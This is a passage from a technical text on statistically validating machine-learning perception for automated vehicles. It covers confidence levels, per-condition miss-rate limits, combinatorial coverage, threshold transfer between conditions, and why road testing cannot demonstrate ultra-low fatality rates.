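| 90% | 11,512 |
| 95% | 14,978 |
| 99% | 23,024 |
| 99.9% | 34,536 |
| 99.99% | 46,048 |

Published cases differ widely in the confidence level they use. The IDx-DR trial used 95%, and Kläs and colleagues used 99.99% for their stop signs. Pai chose δ = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence, to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. Peleska and colleagues start from the train's tolerable hazard rate and an estimated miss probability of 0.04 per channel, and find that δ and the margin of error both have to be around 0.001. Meeting both requirements would take about 370,000 independent images by the normal approximation.

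Matching δ to the failure budget is too cautious because it assumes that a wrongly accepted detector always fails, in which case the total probability of failure could be as high as p + δ. A detector that always fails has no chance of passing, and even one with three times the permitted miss rate passes a failure-free test at 95% confidence only about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). A wrongly accepted detector's miss rate is therefore probably not far above the limit.

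Even when a test gives 95% confidence, far more than 5% of the detectors it accepts can be above the limit. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 detectors, of which 90 are just above the limit and should fail, and 10 are so good that they always pass. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 will also pass, so nearly a third of the accepted detectors will be above the limit. An authority should ask for more confidence when it has little other reason to trust the products it receives, for instance because the manufacturers have no record of careful development.

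When a function must meet several requirements, each test may need more confidence than it would alone. Patel and Jung advise dividing δ by the number of results on which the safety argument relies. This is necessary when the argument adds several bounds together, or when the developer may choose which successful tests to present. It is stricter than necessary when the developer has fixed all the requirements in advance and the function must pass every test. A function that violates one requirement passes the test for it with a probability of at most δ, so the probability that it passes every test is also at most δ.

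## Covering the operating conditions

A detector can pass a test at 95% confidence and still miss almost everything in fog, because the test only sets a bound on average performance across all the conditions in the test data. For example, in *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) ran a detector on a public collection of street images and counted how many of the people in them it found.

| Condition | People in the images | Found | Share found |
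|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% |

Leaving out the 22 people in fog would only raise the overall share from 65.32% to 65.36%, so nobody could tell from it that the detector misses more than three out of four people in fog.

If π(c) is the share of encounters that happen in condition c, and p(c) is the miss rate there, the overall miss rate is

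p = Σ π(c) · p(c).

No term in the sum can be larger than the total, so an overall limit α restricts each condition only to

p(c) ≤ α / π(c).

If 1% of encounters happen in fog, an overall limit of 10% on misses allows the detector to miss every encounter in fog. An overall limit of 2 in 10,000, like Pai's limit for no-entry signs, allows it to miss at most 2% of encounters in fog. A strict overall limit therefore gives some protection in rare conditions, but none in conditions rarer than the limit itself.

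### One limit everywhere or one limit overall

Suppose a detector misses 1 sign in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. If fog makes up 1% of encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.99 · 0.0001 + 0.01 · 0.01, or 1.99 in 10,000, which is just within the budget of 2 in 10,000. But if the same limit applies in every condition, the detector fails, because its miss rate in fog is 50 times the limit.

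The weighted limit follows from the failure budget, which is also an average. It lets the developer accept a weakness in fog as long as fog is rare, but the developer has to know how rare fog is wherever the product will operate. The developer doesn't need to know this if the function has to meet the limit in every condition. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a function that meets the limit in every condition meets it under any mix of them, as Patel and Jung point out. They add that this holds only if the cases within each condition occur in service in the same proportions as in the test. If the fog recordings mostly show thin haze, a good result is weak evidence that the function will work on a route with dense fog.

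The stricter policy also requires more testing, because each condition needs its own 14,978 encounters without a miss. If no detector can meet the limit in one condition, the developer has to exclude that condition from the ODD. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weighted limit and add a looser cap for each condition. With a cap of 20 misses in 10,000, a failure-free test in each condition takes 1,497 encounters, and the detector in the example would fail because of its result in fog. Developers would have to disclose such a result under ISO/PAS 8800, which requires them to identify and report any case in which the function meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space.

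The conversion from error rates per image to error rates per encounter may also have to differ between conditions. The safety case in *The missing link* bounds the rate of dangerous error patterns separately for each condition, and the formula that links these patterns to errors in single images can differ between conditions. This is sensible, because misses that are nearly independent in clear weather may come in long runs in fog.

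### What it costs to cover every combination

Conditions also combine. Hawkins lists six features that can make a stop sign harder to detect.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

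This gives 4 · 4 · 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% in each combination, a developer needs 29 independent images of each, with no misses, or 50,112 images in total. For a limit of 2 in 10,000 per encounter, the total rises to about 26 million encounters.

The data set in Hawkins' example has about 52,000 images across 43 classes of sign, and the team sets aside only a fifth of the images for internal testing. If the classes were equally large, there would be about 240 test images of stop signs, or one for every seven combinations.

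A developer with 50,112 images would probably still fail the test. A detector with a miss rate of 1% in every combination, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 75% chance of passing each 29-image test, so it would fail in about 440 of the 1,728 combinations. It would need a miss rate of about one in a million to have a 95% chance of passing them all. Allowing some misses would solve this problem, but each test would then need more images.

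Pairwise testing reduces the number of combinations. The test set only has to include every pair of values of any two features, such as heavy rain with a severely damaged sign. Hawkins' list has 183 such pairs. Each image contains 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen combinations can cover them all. With 29 images of each combination, the test needs about 580 images instead of 50,112.

The same method works for triples or larger groups. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a data set. Features such as rainfall first have to be divided into classes. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists several applications to perception, including a variant that uses expert knowledge to leave out combinations.

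The argument for stopping at small groups comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that testing combinations of two to four inputs finds more than 90% of software failures. This evidence is weaker for a learned function. A conventional program that mishandles two inputs together tends to fail whenever they coincide, so one test can be enough to find the fault, but a detector may find one damaged sign in heavy rain and miss the next. The 90% figure also covers groups of up to four inputs, whereas 20 combinations can include at most 400 of the 847 possible triples in Hawkins' list. The tests might therefore never include a sign that is half hidden, in fog and in the dark.

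Pairwise coverage is useful for finding weaknesses but doesn't give a miss rate for each condition. Hawkins has experts add combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. A developer could use pairs for broad coverage and spend most of the remaining effort on the few combinations singled out by experts or in earlier tests.

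### Synthetic rain and fog

Hawkins' team finds too few images with heavy rain and fills the gap with synthetic ones. Simple mathematical models add fog to existing photographs, and generative AI adds glare and rain. People then check a random sample of the AI's images to make sure they are relevant and accurate.

This check shows that the images look right to people, but a detector may react to details that people don't notice. To use the images for a threshold, the developer has to show that the detector misses signs about as often in synthetic rain as in real rain. The developer can test this directly by comparing the miss rates in a condition for which both kinds of image exist, such as light rain. If both rates are about 10%, the developer needs about 1,200 independent images of each kind to rule out that the real rate is more than 2 percentage points higher. Testing one combination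 with real images takes only 29, so synthetic images save effort only if the developer can use the same generator for many combinations. The developer also has to argue that a generator that works for light rain works for heavy rain, where there are few real images to compare.

A hundred rainy versions of one photograph don't count as a hundred independent tests, because they all show the same sign on the same street. The developer should also avoid using the same generator for training and testing, because the detector might learn to handle that generator's rain but not real rain.

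In Hawkins' robustness test, the selected detector keeps its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. Someone has to translate that setting into visibility in metres before it can support a claim about fog. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong and colleagues, similarly accepts simulation as evidence only if the developer justifies its fidelity, covers enough scenarios and validates it with at least some real-world tests.

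### Are these the right features?

Filling all 1,728 combinations shows how the detector performs with respect to six features, which don't include snow, the background behind the sign or the distance to it. If the detector misses signs in front of red-brick walls, every combination may contain a few such signs, and all the results will still look acceptable. In the earlier tests of the SMIRK pedestrian brake, the complete system missed the construction worker far more often than the woman in business clothes. A table of weather and light would have hidden this difference. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that failures may cluster in conditions that their classes don't distinguish, such as dark clothing at night.

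Engineers can choose features more systematically by working back from the hazard. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They list the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each ability depends on. They then use a fault tree to link the hazard of hitting a pedestrian to measurable features. They also give vague terms numerical limits, defining heavy rain as at least 0.77 centimetres an hour and the most severe fog as visibility below 60 metres. Hawkins' "high" rain needs a definition like this before two people can sort the same images consistently.

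Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then refine these limits using a decision tree, a program that learns yes-or-no rules from data, in this case simulated drives. An engineer needs to check the resulting rules. If the fog value in the rules is visibility in metres, as it is in the paper's table of limits, one pair of rules allows the car to operate in very heavy rain when visibility is below 2.6 kilometres but not when it is better. This seems to be an accident of the simulated data rather than a real limit on when the car can park safely.

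The test results can also reveal that a feature is missing from the list. Suppose a detector misses 10% of signs in heavy rain at night, but none in half of the recordings and 20% in the other half. If each recording has enough signs to rule out chance, the two halves differ in a feature that isn't on the list, and the developer should look for it. This only works for features that vary within the test data, so it can't reveal conditions that the data don't include.

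### Does a threshold still hold in another condition?

Developers can't test every condition equally well, so they would like to apply results from one condition to another. In an October 2026 study, Patel and Jung test whether this works for a detector that finds cars with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Four separately trained networks examine each frame, and the detector reports a car only if at least three of them find it. The system calculates each detection's uncertainty from either how much the networks' boxes differ (the spatial indicator) or how low their confidence is (the existence indicator). It rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

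To meet Patel and Jung's performance target, the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame must average no more than α over all frames. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so the system could meet any limit by rejecting everything. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that each threshold keeps.

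The thresholds come from a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It selects a setting for a finished model so that

P(error rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

In Patel and Jung's version, the candidates run from the strictest threshold to the most lenient. For each one, a statistical test checks whether the data rule out an error rate above α. The procedure stops at the first candidate that fails and selects the last one that passed. Testing 100 candidates this way doesn't require dividing δ by 100, as repeated attempts at a test would. The procedure can accept a bad candidate only if it accepts the first bad one in the order, which happens with a probability of at most δ. At a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 independent units without an error, compared with 757 if δ were divided by 100.

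The guarantee holds only for independent data from the same distribution as the data used to select the threshold. Patel and Jung therefore select a threshold in one condition, apply it unchanged in another, and calculate a confidence interval for the error rate there. The target is "applicable" in the new condition if the whole interval is at or below the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" otherwise.

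They transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public data sets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. Counting every frame as independent, they reached a decision in 168 of 240 outcomes. At the 1% limit, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI with the spatial indicator was inapplicable in all five random divisions of the data. Some transfers between near and far cars failed in one or three divisions. At the 10% limit, transfers to far cars and to rain failed in at least four divisions with at least one indicator.

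The next table shows what changed in three of these transfers. AUROC measures how well an indicator separates correct detections from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

| Transfer | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.92 → 0.85 | 34% → 76% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.84 → 0.86 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.75 → 0.91 | 35% → 55% |

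With a threshold selected for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain. A developer who watched only AUROC would have expected trouble at a distance but not in rain. The indicator separated right from wrong detections as well as before, but there were more wrong ones to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames. Patel and Jung caution that the rain and clear recordings also differ in location and traffic, so the rain may not be the cause.

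Transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Most of this loss probably comes from the limit rather than the transfer, since thresholds selected in the same condition kept a median of at most 33%. On KITTI, the detector finds 86% of the labelled cars before any rejection, so keeping 29% of the correct detections would leave about a quarter of the labelled cars detected. On nuScenes, where the detector finds 40%, about 12% would remain detected. A limit on wrong detections can therefore make a car more dangerous unless there is also a limit on missed objects, which Patel and Jung recommend.

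### Frames are plentiful and recordings are not

Frames from one recording are not independent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each recording as one unit. They reached a decision in only 5 of the 240 outcomes, all "applicable" and all at the exploratory limit of 10%. Even these are weak evidence, because with a 2.5% chance of error in each outcome, up to six of the 240 could be wrong on average. The data do not show whether transferred thresholds meet the target limits.

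Patel and Jung had too few recordings to get any other result. For each condition, the zero-failure bound at the 1% limit requires 299 recordings to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. KITTI has 3,769 frames from 45 drives. Patel and Jung could not use the networks' training recordings, and they had to divide the rest between selection and testing. This left 9 to 12 rain recordings for each step, but even a 10% limit requires at least 29.

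Such data sets are suitable for training and comparing detectors, where many labelled frames are useful. A car that is already driving can easily record more frames, but another independent recording requires a different street or day. At 20 seconds each, the 667 recordings needed for rain would last less than four hours in total. However, if the share of recordings with rain were the same as in nuScenes, a team would have to collect about 4,200 recordings to get them. The team would do better to send its cars out whenever it rains and correct for the extra rain when calculating the overall error rate.

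Until such data exist, a developer can choose between a separate threshold for each condition and a common threshold that passes in all of them. Separate thresholds keep more correct detections, but the car has to recognise the condition, and a faulty rain sensor would then add errors. A common threshold avoids this problem but rejects more correct detections. For near and far cars, Patel and Jung's common threshold never produced a "not applicable" outcome, but it kept fewer of the near cars, which usually matter most, than a threshold selected for them.

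### Many small cells instead of a few conditions

Dong and colleagues calculate the same weighted sum without naming any conditions. Their reliability model divides the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate π, the probability that an input in service falls into it, and p, the share of its inputs that the network gets wrong. They estimate π from the density of the collected data, which must represent the operational profile. They estimate p by testing the network on random inputs from the cell and counting the errors.

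The model is demonstrated on a network that sorts points in a square into two classes. With the square divided into 62,500 cells, the average error rate is 0.30% if all cells count equally and 0.49% if each is weighted by how often inputs fall in it, as given by the profile. Weighting raises the figure because the network errs mostly near the border between the classes, where inputs are also common.

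On ordinary test data, however, the same network gets 1.8% wrong, almost four times the model's estimate. One likely reason is that, in cells without data, the model takes the network's own majority output as the correct answer. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the cell counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suggest having people label more cells where the network might do badly. The published confidence limit of 0.490% is also surprisingly close to the estimate of 0.489%. Inserting the published variance into their formula gives a limit of about 0.9%. A developer whose test data follow the operational profile shouldn't replace a worse test result with this model's estimate.

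The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so for images the model has to compress each one into 8 or 16 numbers and check only a random sample of cells. It then tests small disturbances around existing images. This adds information about how stable the network's answers are near those images, but small disturbances don't turn a sunny street into a foggy one, so the method can't replace recordings made in fog.

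### Stating how uncertain an estimate is

CUBICS keeps a separate estimate for each named condition and records how much evidence supports it. It uses subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The expected success rate is b + a · u, where a is the rate assumed without any data, here 0.5. For the 22 people in fog, b is 0.21, d is 0.71 and u is 0.08, so the expected success rate is 0.25. The same counts define a beta distribution, which gives a 95% range of about 10% to 44%. The detector is clearly worse in fog, but this range is too wide to show precisely how much worse. The data contain only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Dividing detections by trucks would give a success rate of zero. Subjective logic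 gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the developer needs more data before drawing any conclusion.

Herd and colleagues combine the opinions for the separate conditions, weighting each by how often its condition occurs. They can also add evidence while the system runs in shadow mode, processing real traffic without controlling the car. If the weather classifier assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather, a miss counts as 0.8 failures in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. A poor classifier weakens the method, because successes on clear days then count partly toward fog and make the results there look better.

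The combined estimate has the same expected value as the simple total, but its uncertainty is 15 to 25 times as high, depending on the kind of object. Herd and colleagues conclude that the simple total can understate the uncertainty, which is right if the mix of conditions in service is unknown or may change. But if the test cases are independent random draws from the real mix, an ordinary confidence interval for the average is valid without dividing the data by condition. Some of the difference also seems to come from the calculation itself. Each condition starts with its own uncertainty of 1, so dividing the same data among twice as many conditions roughly doubles the combined uncertainty, even though the detector is the same.

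CUBICS is therefore more useful for deciding where to test than whether to accept. If a condition has a low success rate and low uncertainty, the developer needs a better detector or a narrower ODD. If the uncertainty is high, the developer needs more data. An acceptance decision still requires a confidence bound for each condition that matters. CUBICS also has the same problem with the 1,728 combinations as any method that lists conditions. With dozens of features, most combinations would have almost no data, and their estimates would mostly reflect the starting assumption.

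### When conditions change after release

A weighted limit is valid only for the operational profile used to calculate it. The detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog meets its budget when 1% of encounters are in fog. If the manufacturer sells the product in a region where that share is 2%, the overall miss rate rises to 2.98 in 10,000, almost 50% above the budget. The safety case should therefore state the range of profiles it covers, in this case fog in no more than about 1% of encounters. A detector that met the limit in every condition would stay within budget even if the share of fog changed.

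Neither policy remains valid if the error rate within a condition changes, which can happen when a camera lens ages, a city replaces its signs, or a new kind of vehicle appears. The developer has to notice the change and then repeat the tests for the affected conditions.

A change in the profile is easier to notice, because detecting it doesn't require labelled images. A manufacturer can compare weather records or the cars' own data with the shares assumed in the safety case. Dong and colleagues propose updating the profile continuously and adding a detector for sudden changes. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a measure based on the difference between two data sets. A manufacturer could apply such a measure to service and test data to find combinations that the cars now meet but the test never included.

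Detecting a rise in the error rate usually requires labelled data. Patel and Jung suggest monitoring the uncertainty values instead. This would probably have revealed the change between their two data sets, where the typical spatial value of a correct detection fell from 0.23 to 0.12. But in rain, the typical existence values moved by at most 0.03, while the average share of wrong detections among those accepted at the 10% limit nearly doubled. A monitor of this kind could therefore miss such an increase in wrong detections.

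CUBICS gives all observations equal weight, however old they are, so old evidence can also hide a decline. Suppose a detector has found 65% of 4,000 people, but then its lens wears and it finds only 40% of the next 400. The combined estimate is still 62.7%. Herd and colleagues name this as a limitation and plan to give older evidence less weight. But that also limits how much a manufacturer can ever claim. If a fleet records 1,000 independent encounters a month and old evidence loses a tenth of its weight each month, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 10,000 encounters. Showing that the budget of 2 in 10,000 is met at 95% confidence takes 14,978 encounters, so the manufacturer would need a larger fleet or a good reason to believe that the older evidence still applies.

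## Hazardous events too rare to test for

Showing that a warning system misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 takes 14,978 encounters without a miss, which is laborious but possible. Limits for a whole vehicle are much lower. By the same calculation, showing that a vehicle meets the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours without a death, or about three and a half years of non-stop driving by 1,000 cars. Aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours.

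### Why testing runs out

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average. One copy would take more than a million years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

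Finding and fixing mistakes during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, one at a time. Its failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to find the last of these bugs. The effect of retraining a network on its failures is even harder to extrapolate, because retraining can also change the network's output for every other input.

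The expected test time is shorter for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can run ten a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A neural network can also process recorded encounters faster than a car can drive through them. But somebody first has to record and label enough independent encounters, so computing speed is rarely what limits testing.

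Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer can expect from a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer had no opinion about the failure rate beforehand, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini also considered past success with the same development method, redundancy and mathematical proof. They found that combining such evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but not claims anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

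Later readers often took earlier work to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject this reading because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They add that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results then limit confidence.

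### What driverless mileage can show

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to cars in 2016. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher rate, the number of miles without a death has to be

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. This shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody dies. To show that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate H are better, the expected distance is

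n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²,

where λ is the cars' own death rate. With H = 1.09 and λ = 0.87 per 100 million miles, this is about 5 billion miles, and even then the cars have only about an even chance of passing.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that such estimates are inaccurate when there are few crashes, because they rely on the normal distribution, and proposes a criterion for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for the 5 billion miles, over which about 43 people would die. For small numbers of deaths, the exact Poisson calculation is easy. The next table uses the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles and treats each death as a separate event.

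| Deaths in the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 at 95% confidence | Measured rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 0 |
| 1 | 395 million | 0.25 |
| 2 | 525 million | 0.38 |
| 5 | 876 million | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.4 billion | 0.71 |

Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Human drivers average about one reported injury over that distance. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, reported 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025. At the national death rate, about 1.5 people would die over that distance. Even if nobody had died, the true rate could still be 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the national average.

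The same mileage is enough for a claim about injuries. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 98 over that distance. If a driverless fleet had 81 or fewer, that would support a claim of a lower rate at 95% confidence. But the comparison must also be fair. Driverless taxis work mostly in cities and avoid some conditions, whereas the national figures include motorways, old cars and motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. The miles also come from many software versions, so the total applies to the current version only if the changes have not made it less safe.

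Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years with 100 cars. A December 2025 comment on a safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, correctly points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover this distance in 14 years. But driving that many cars would no longer be a test before release. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die during the data collection.

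### Ways to shorten the test

Lowering the required confidence level is the easiest way to reduce the test mileage, but it makes a dangerous system more likely to pass. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its example. At 99%, the test would be more than four times as long. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

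Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods that aim to reduce the amount of test driving while keeping the same confidence. They rated each method on four questions and call the ratings subjective. The table replaces their symbols with words.

| Method | Can the saving be calculated? | Is the result valid? | Is it ready to use? | Does it work without knowledge of the system's inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
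| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | good | fair to good | good | good |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | good | fair to good | fair to good | poor to good |
| Choosing difficult test routes | poor to good | poor | poor | fair to good |
| Extreme value analysis | good | poor to good | fair | poor to good |
| Bayesian statistics | good | poor to good | poor to good | good |
| Testing selected scenarios | fair to good | fair | fair | poor to good |

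They found no method that could fully replace test driving. The best-rated method, in the first row, is the conversion from harm to hazardous behaviour that cut the test for needless braking from 30 million hours to 30,000.

### Counting precursors

Developers can take the decomposition a step further and count an event that has to happen before the hazardous behaviour. An emergency brake, for example, brakes needlessly only after it has wrongly predicted a collision. Most wrong predictions are harmless because later checks stop them, so

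R(needless braking) = R(wrong prediction) · P(braking | wrong prediction).

In the earlier example, the car was allowed to brake needlessly once in 3 million kilometres, and a direct test took 9 million kilometres. Suppose the developers can show that at most 1 in 100 wrong predictions leads to braking. The car can then be allowed one wrong prediction every 30,000 kilometres. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developers can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two estimates. The test for wrong predictions then takes about 111,000 kilometres.

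This saving disappears if the developers have to demonstrate the 1 in 100 figure on the same test drives. They need 368 wrong predictions, none of which leads to braking, and a car at the limit would have to drive 11 million kilometres to produce that many. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to run the new software on recordings from earlier vehicles, which a manufacturer may already have in large numbers.

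The proposal works only if the old recordings produce the same kinds of wrong prediction as the new car will. A new camera or a different mounting position could change them. If 5% of wrong predictions lead to braking in the new car instead of 1%, the car can pass both tests and still brake needlessly five times too often. No established method exists for correcting the old figure. The developers must also ensure that every route to the hazardous behaviour goes through the precursor they count. If a detector never reports a particular kind of obstacle, that failure would not appear in a count of objects it briefly lost.

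### Importance sampling in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous encounters much more often than a road does. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated encounter a weight. If p(x) is the probability of encounter x in service and q(x) its probability in the simulation, the estimate from n simulated encounters is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · Σ e(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where e is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

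Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 1 of 10,000 encounters. The developers simulate 10,000 encounters and have a pedestrian step out in half of them. Each of those 5,000 encounters gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If the car fails in 50 of them and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 · 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. With ordinary sampling, the developers would have to simulate about 50 million encounters to see 50 failures.

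But the 5,000 ordinary encounters carry a weight of about 2 each. A single failure among them would add 2 in 10,000 to the estimate and make it about 200 times as high. Even with no failures, these encounters show only that the failure rate in ordinary encounters is below 6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The method is efficient if the developers know where the failures are, but it can give a misleadingly low estimate if they are wrong.

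The estimate also depends on p(x), which Burton says nobody can characterise perfectly for a task as complex as driving. If pedestrians step out from behind vans three times as often as assumed, the true failure rate is three times as high as estimated. The estimate depends just as much on the simulator, and Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate to replace road tests completely. A simulated pedestrian may be easier to detect than a real one in a wet coat, and running more simulations would not reveal the difference.

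Developers could in principle apply the same weights to real test drives on difficult routes, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published attempt to do so. A route has so many features that its weight is hard to calculate, and a stretch of road where the system once failed may not have caused the failure.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates how often something very large happens from how often moderately large things happen. For a car, engineers might measure how hard it has to brake in each encounter to avoid a collision. Let r(u) be the rate at which this value exceeds a high threshold u. A standard formula for the rate at which it exceeds a still higher value x is

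r(x) = r(u) · [1 + ξ · (x − u) / σ]^(−1/ξ).

The data determine the scale σ and the shape ξ, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. When ξ is zero, the bracket and its exponent become exp(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose a car has to brake harder than 4 m/s² once every 100 hours, σ is 0.5 m/s², and a collision becomes unavoidable above 9 m/s². The estimated collision rate then depends heavily on ξ.

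| Shape ξ | Estimated collisions per hour |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| +0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

A 10,000-hour test would contain about 100 near misses, from which engineers could estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.1. That error is too large to distinguish the three rows reliably. Still, even the highest collision rate among them is about 30 times lower than the upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour that 10,000 hours without a collision would establish directly.

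Betschinske and colleagues tried this on recordings of ordinary driving. They report that their estimates agreed with accident statistics and required far less driving than a direct test, but depended strongly on how they measured closeness to a collision.

The method assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when a car follows too closely, because slightly short gaps are common and very short ones are rare. It is less plausible when a detector works well on every familiar object but doesn't recognise a lorry lying on its side. The car then drives into the lorry without braking, and thousands of hours of encounters that it handled well contain no sign that this could happen. Before relying on the extrapolation for a learned function, engineers should therefore check whether past serious failures developed gradually.

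### Adding a prior belief

Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, which describes what the assessors believed before the test. The choice of prior can reduce the number of test miles required without any additional evidence. A flat prior requires as many failure-free miles as the ordinary calculation, while Jeffreys' prior, another common choice when assessors claim no prior knowledge, requires about 36% fewer. Betschinske and colleagues point out that Jeffreys' prior gives more weight to rates near zero, and they recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include expert knowledge.

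Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessors for less. They don't have to describe a whole distribution, only to state one belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below ε". The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with this statement. Let B be the limit they want to confirm, θ their prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and n the number of hours without a failure. In the worst case, the good systems are all exactly at ε and the bad ones only just above B, where they are hardest to expose. The confidence that the rate is at most B is then at least

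θ · exp(−εn) / [θ · exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) · exp(−Bn)].

For a limit B of 10⁻⁷ per hour and an ε of 10⁻⁸, the results are as follows.

| Prior confidence θ | After 1 million hours | After 10 million hours | Hours needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 21.5% | 57 million |
| 50% | 52.2% | 71.1% | 33 million |
| 90% | 90.8% | 95.7% | 8.3 million |

Assessors who start out 90% confident need less than a third of the 30 million hours of testing in the ordinary calculation. But after a million hours, their confidence has risen only to 90.8%, so almost all of it comes from what they believed before the test. Assessors who start out 95% confident don't need to test at all. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warned in 1993 that anyone who wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand has to believe in the million hours before testing.

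The prior therefore needs its own evidence, which could come from the developer's record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes would give a probability of 90%. But a success here means a system with a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and nobody could have shown that for the eight earlier systems without billions of hours of operation. The new system would also have to be similar to them, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

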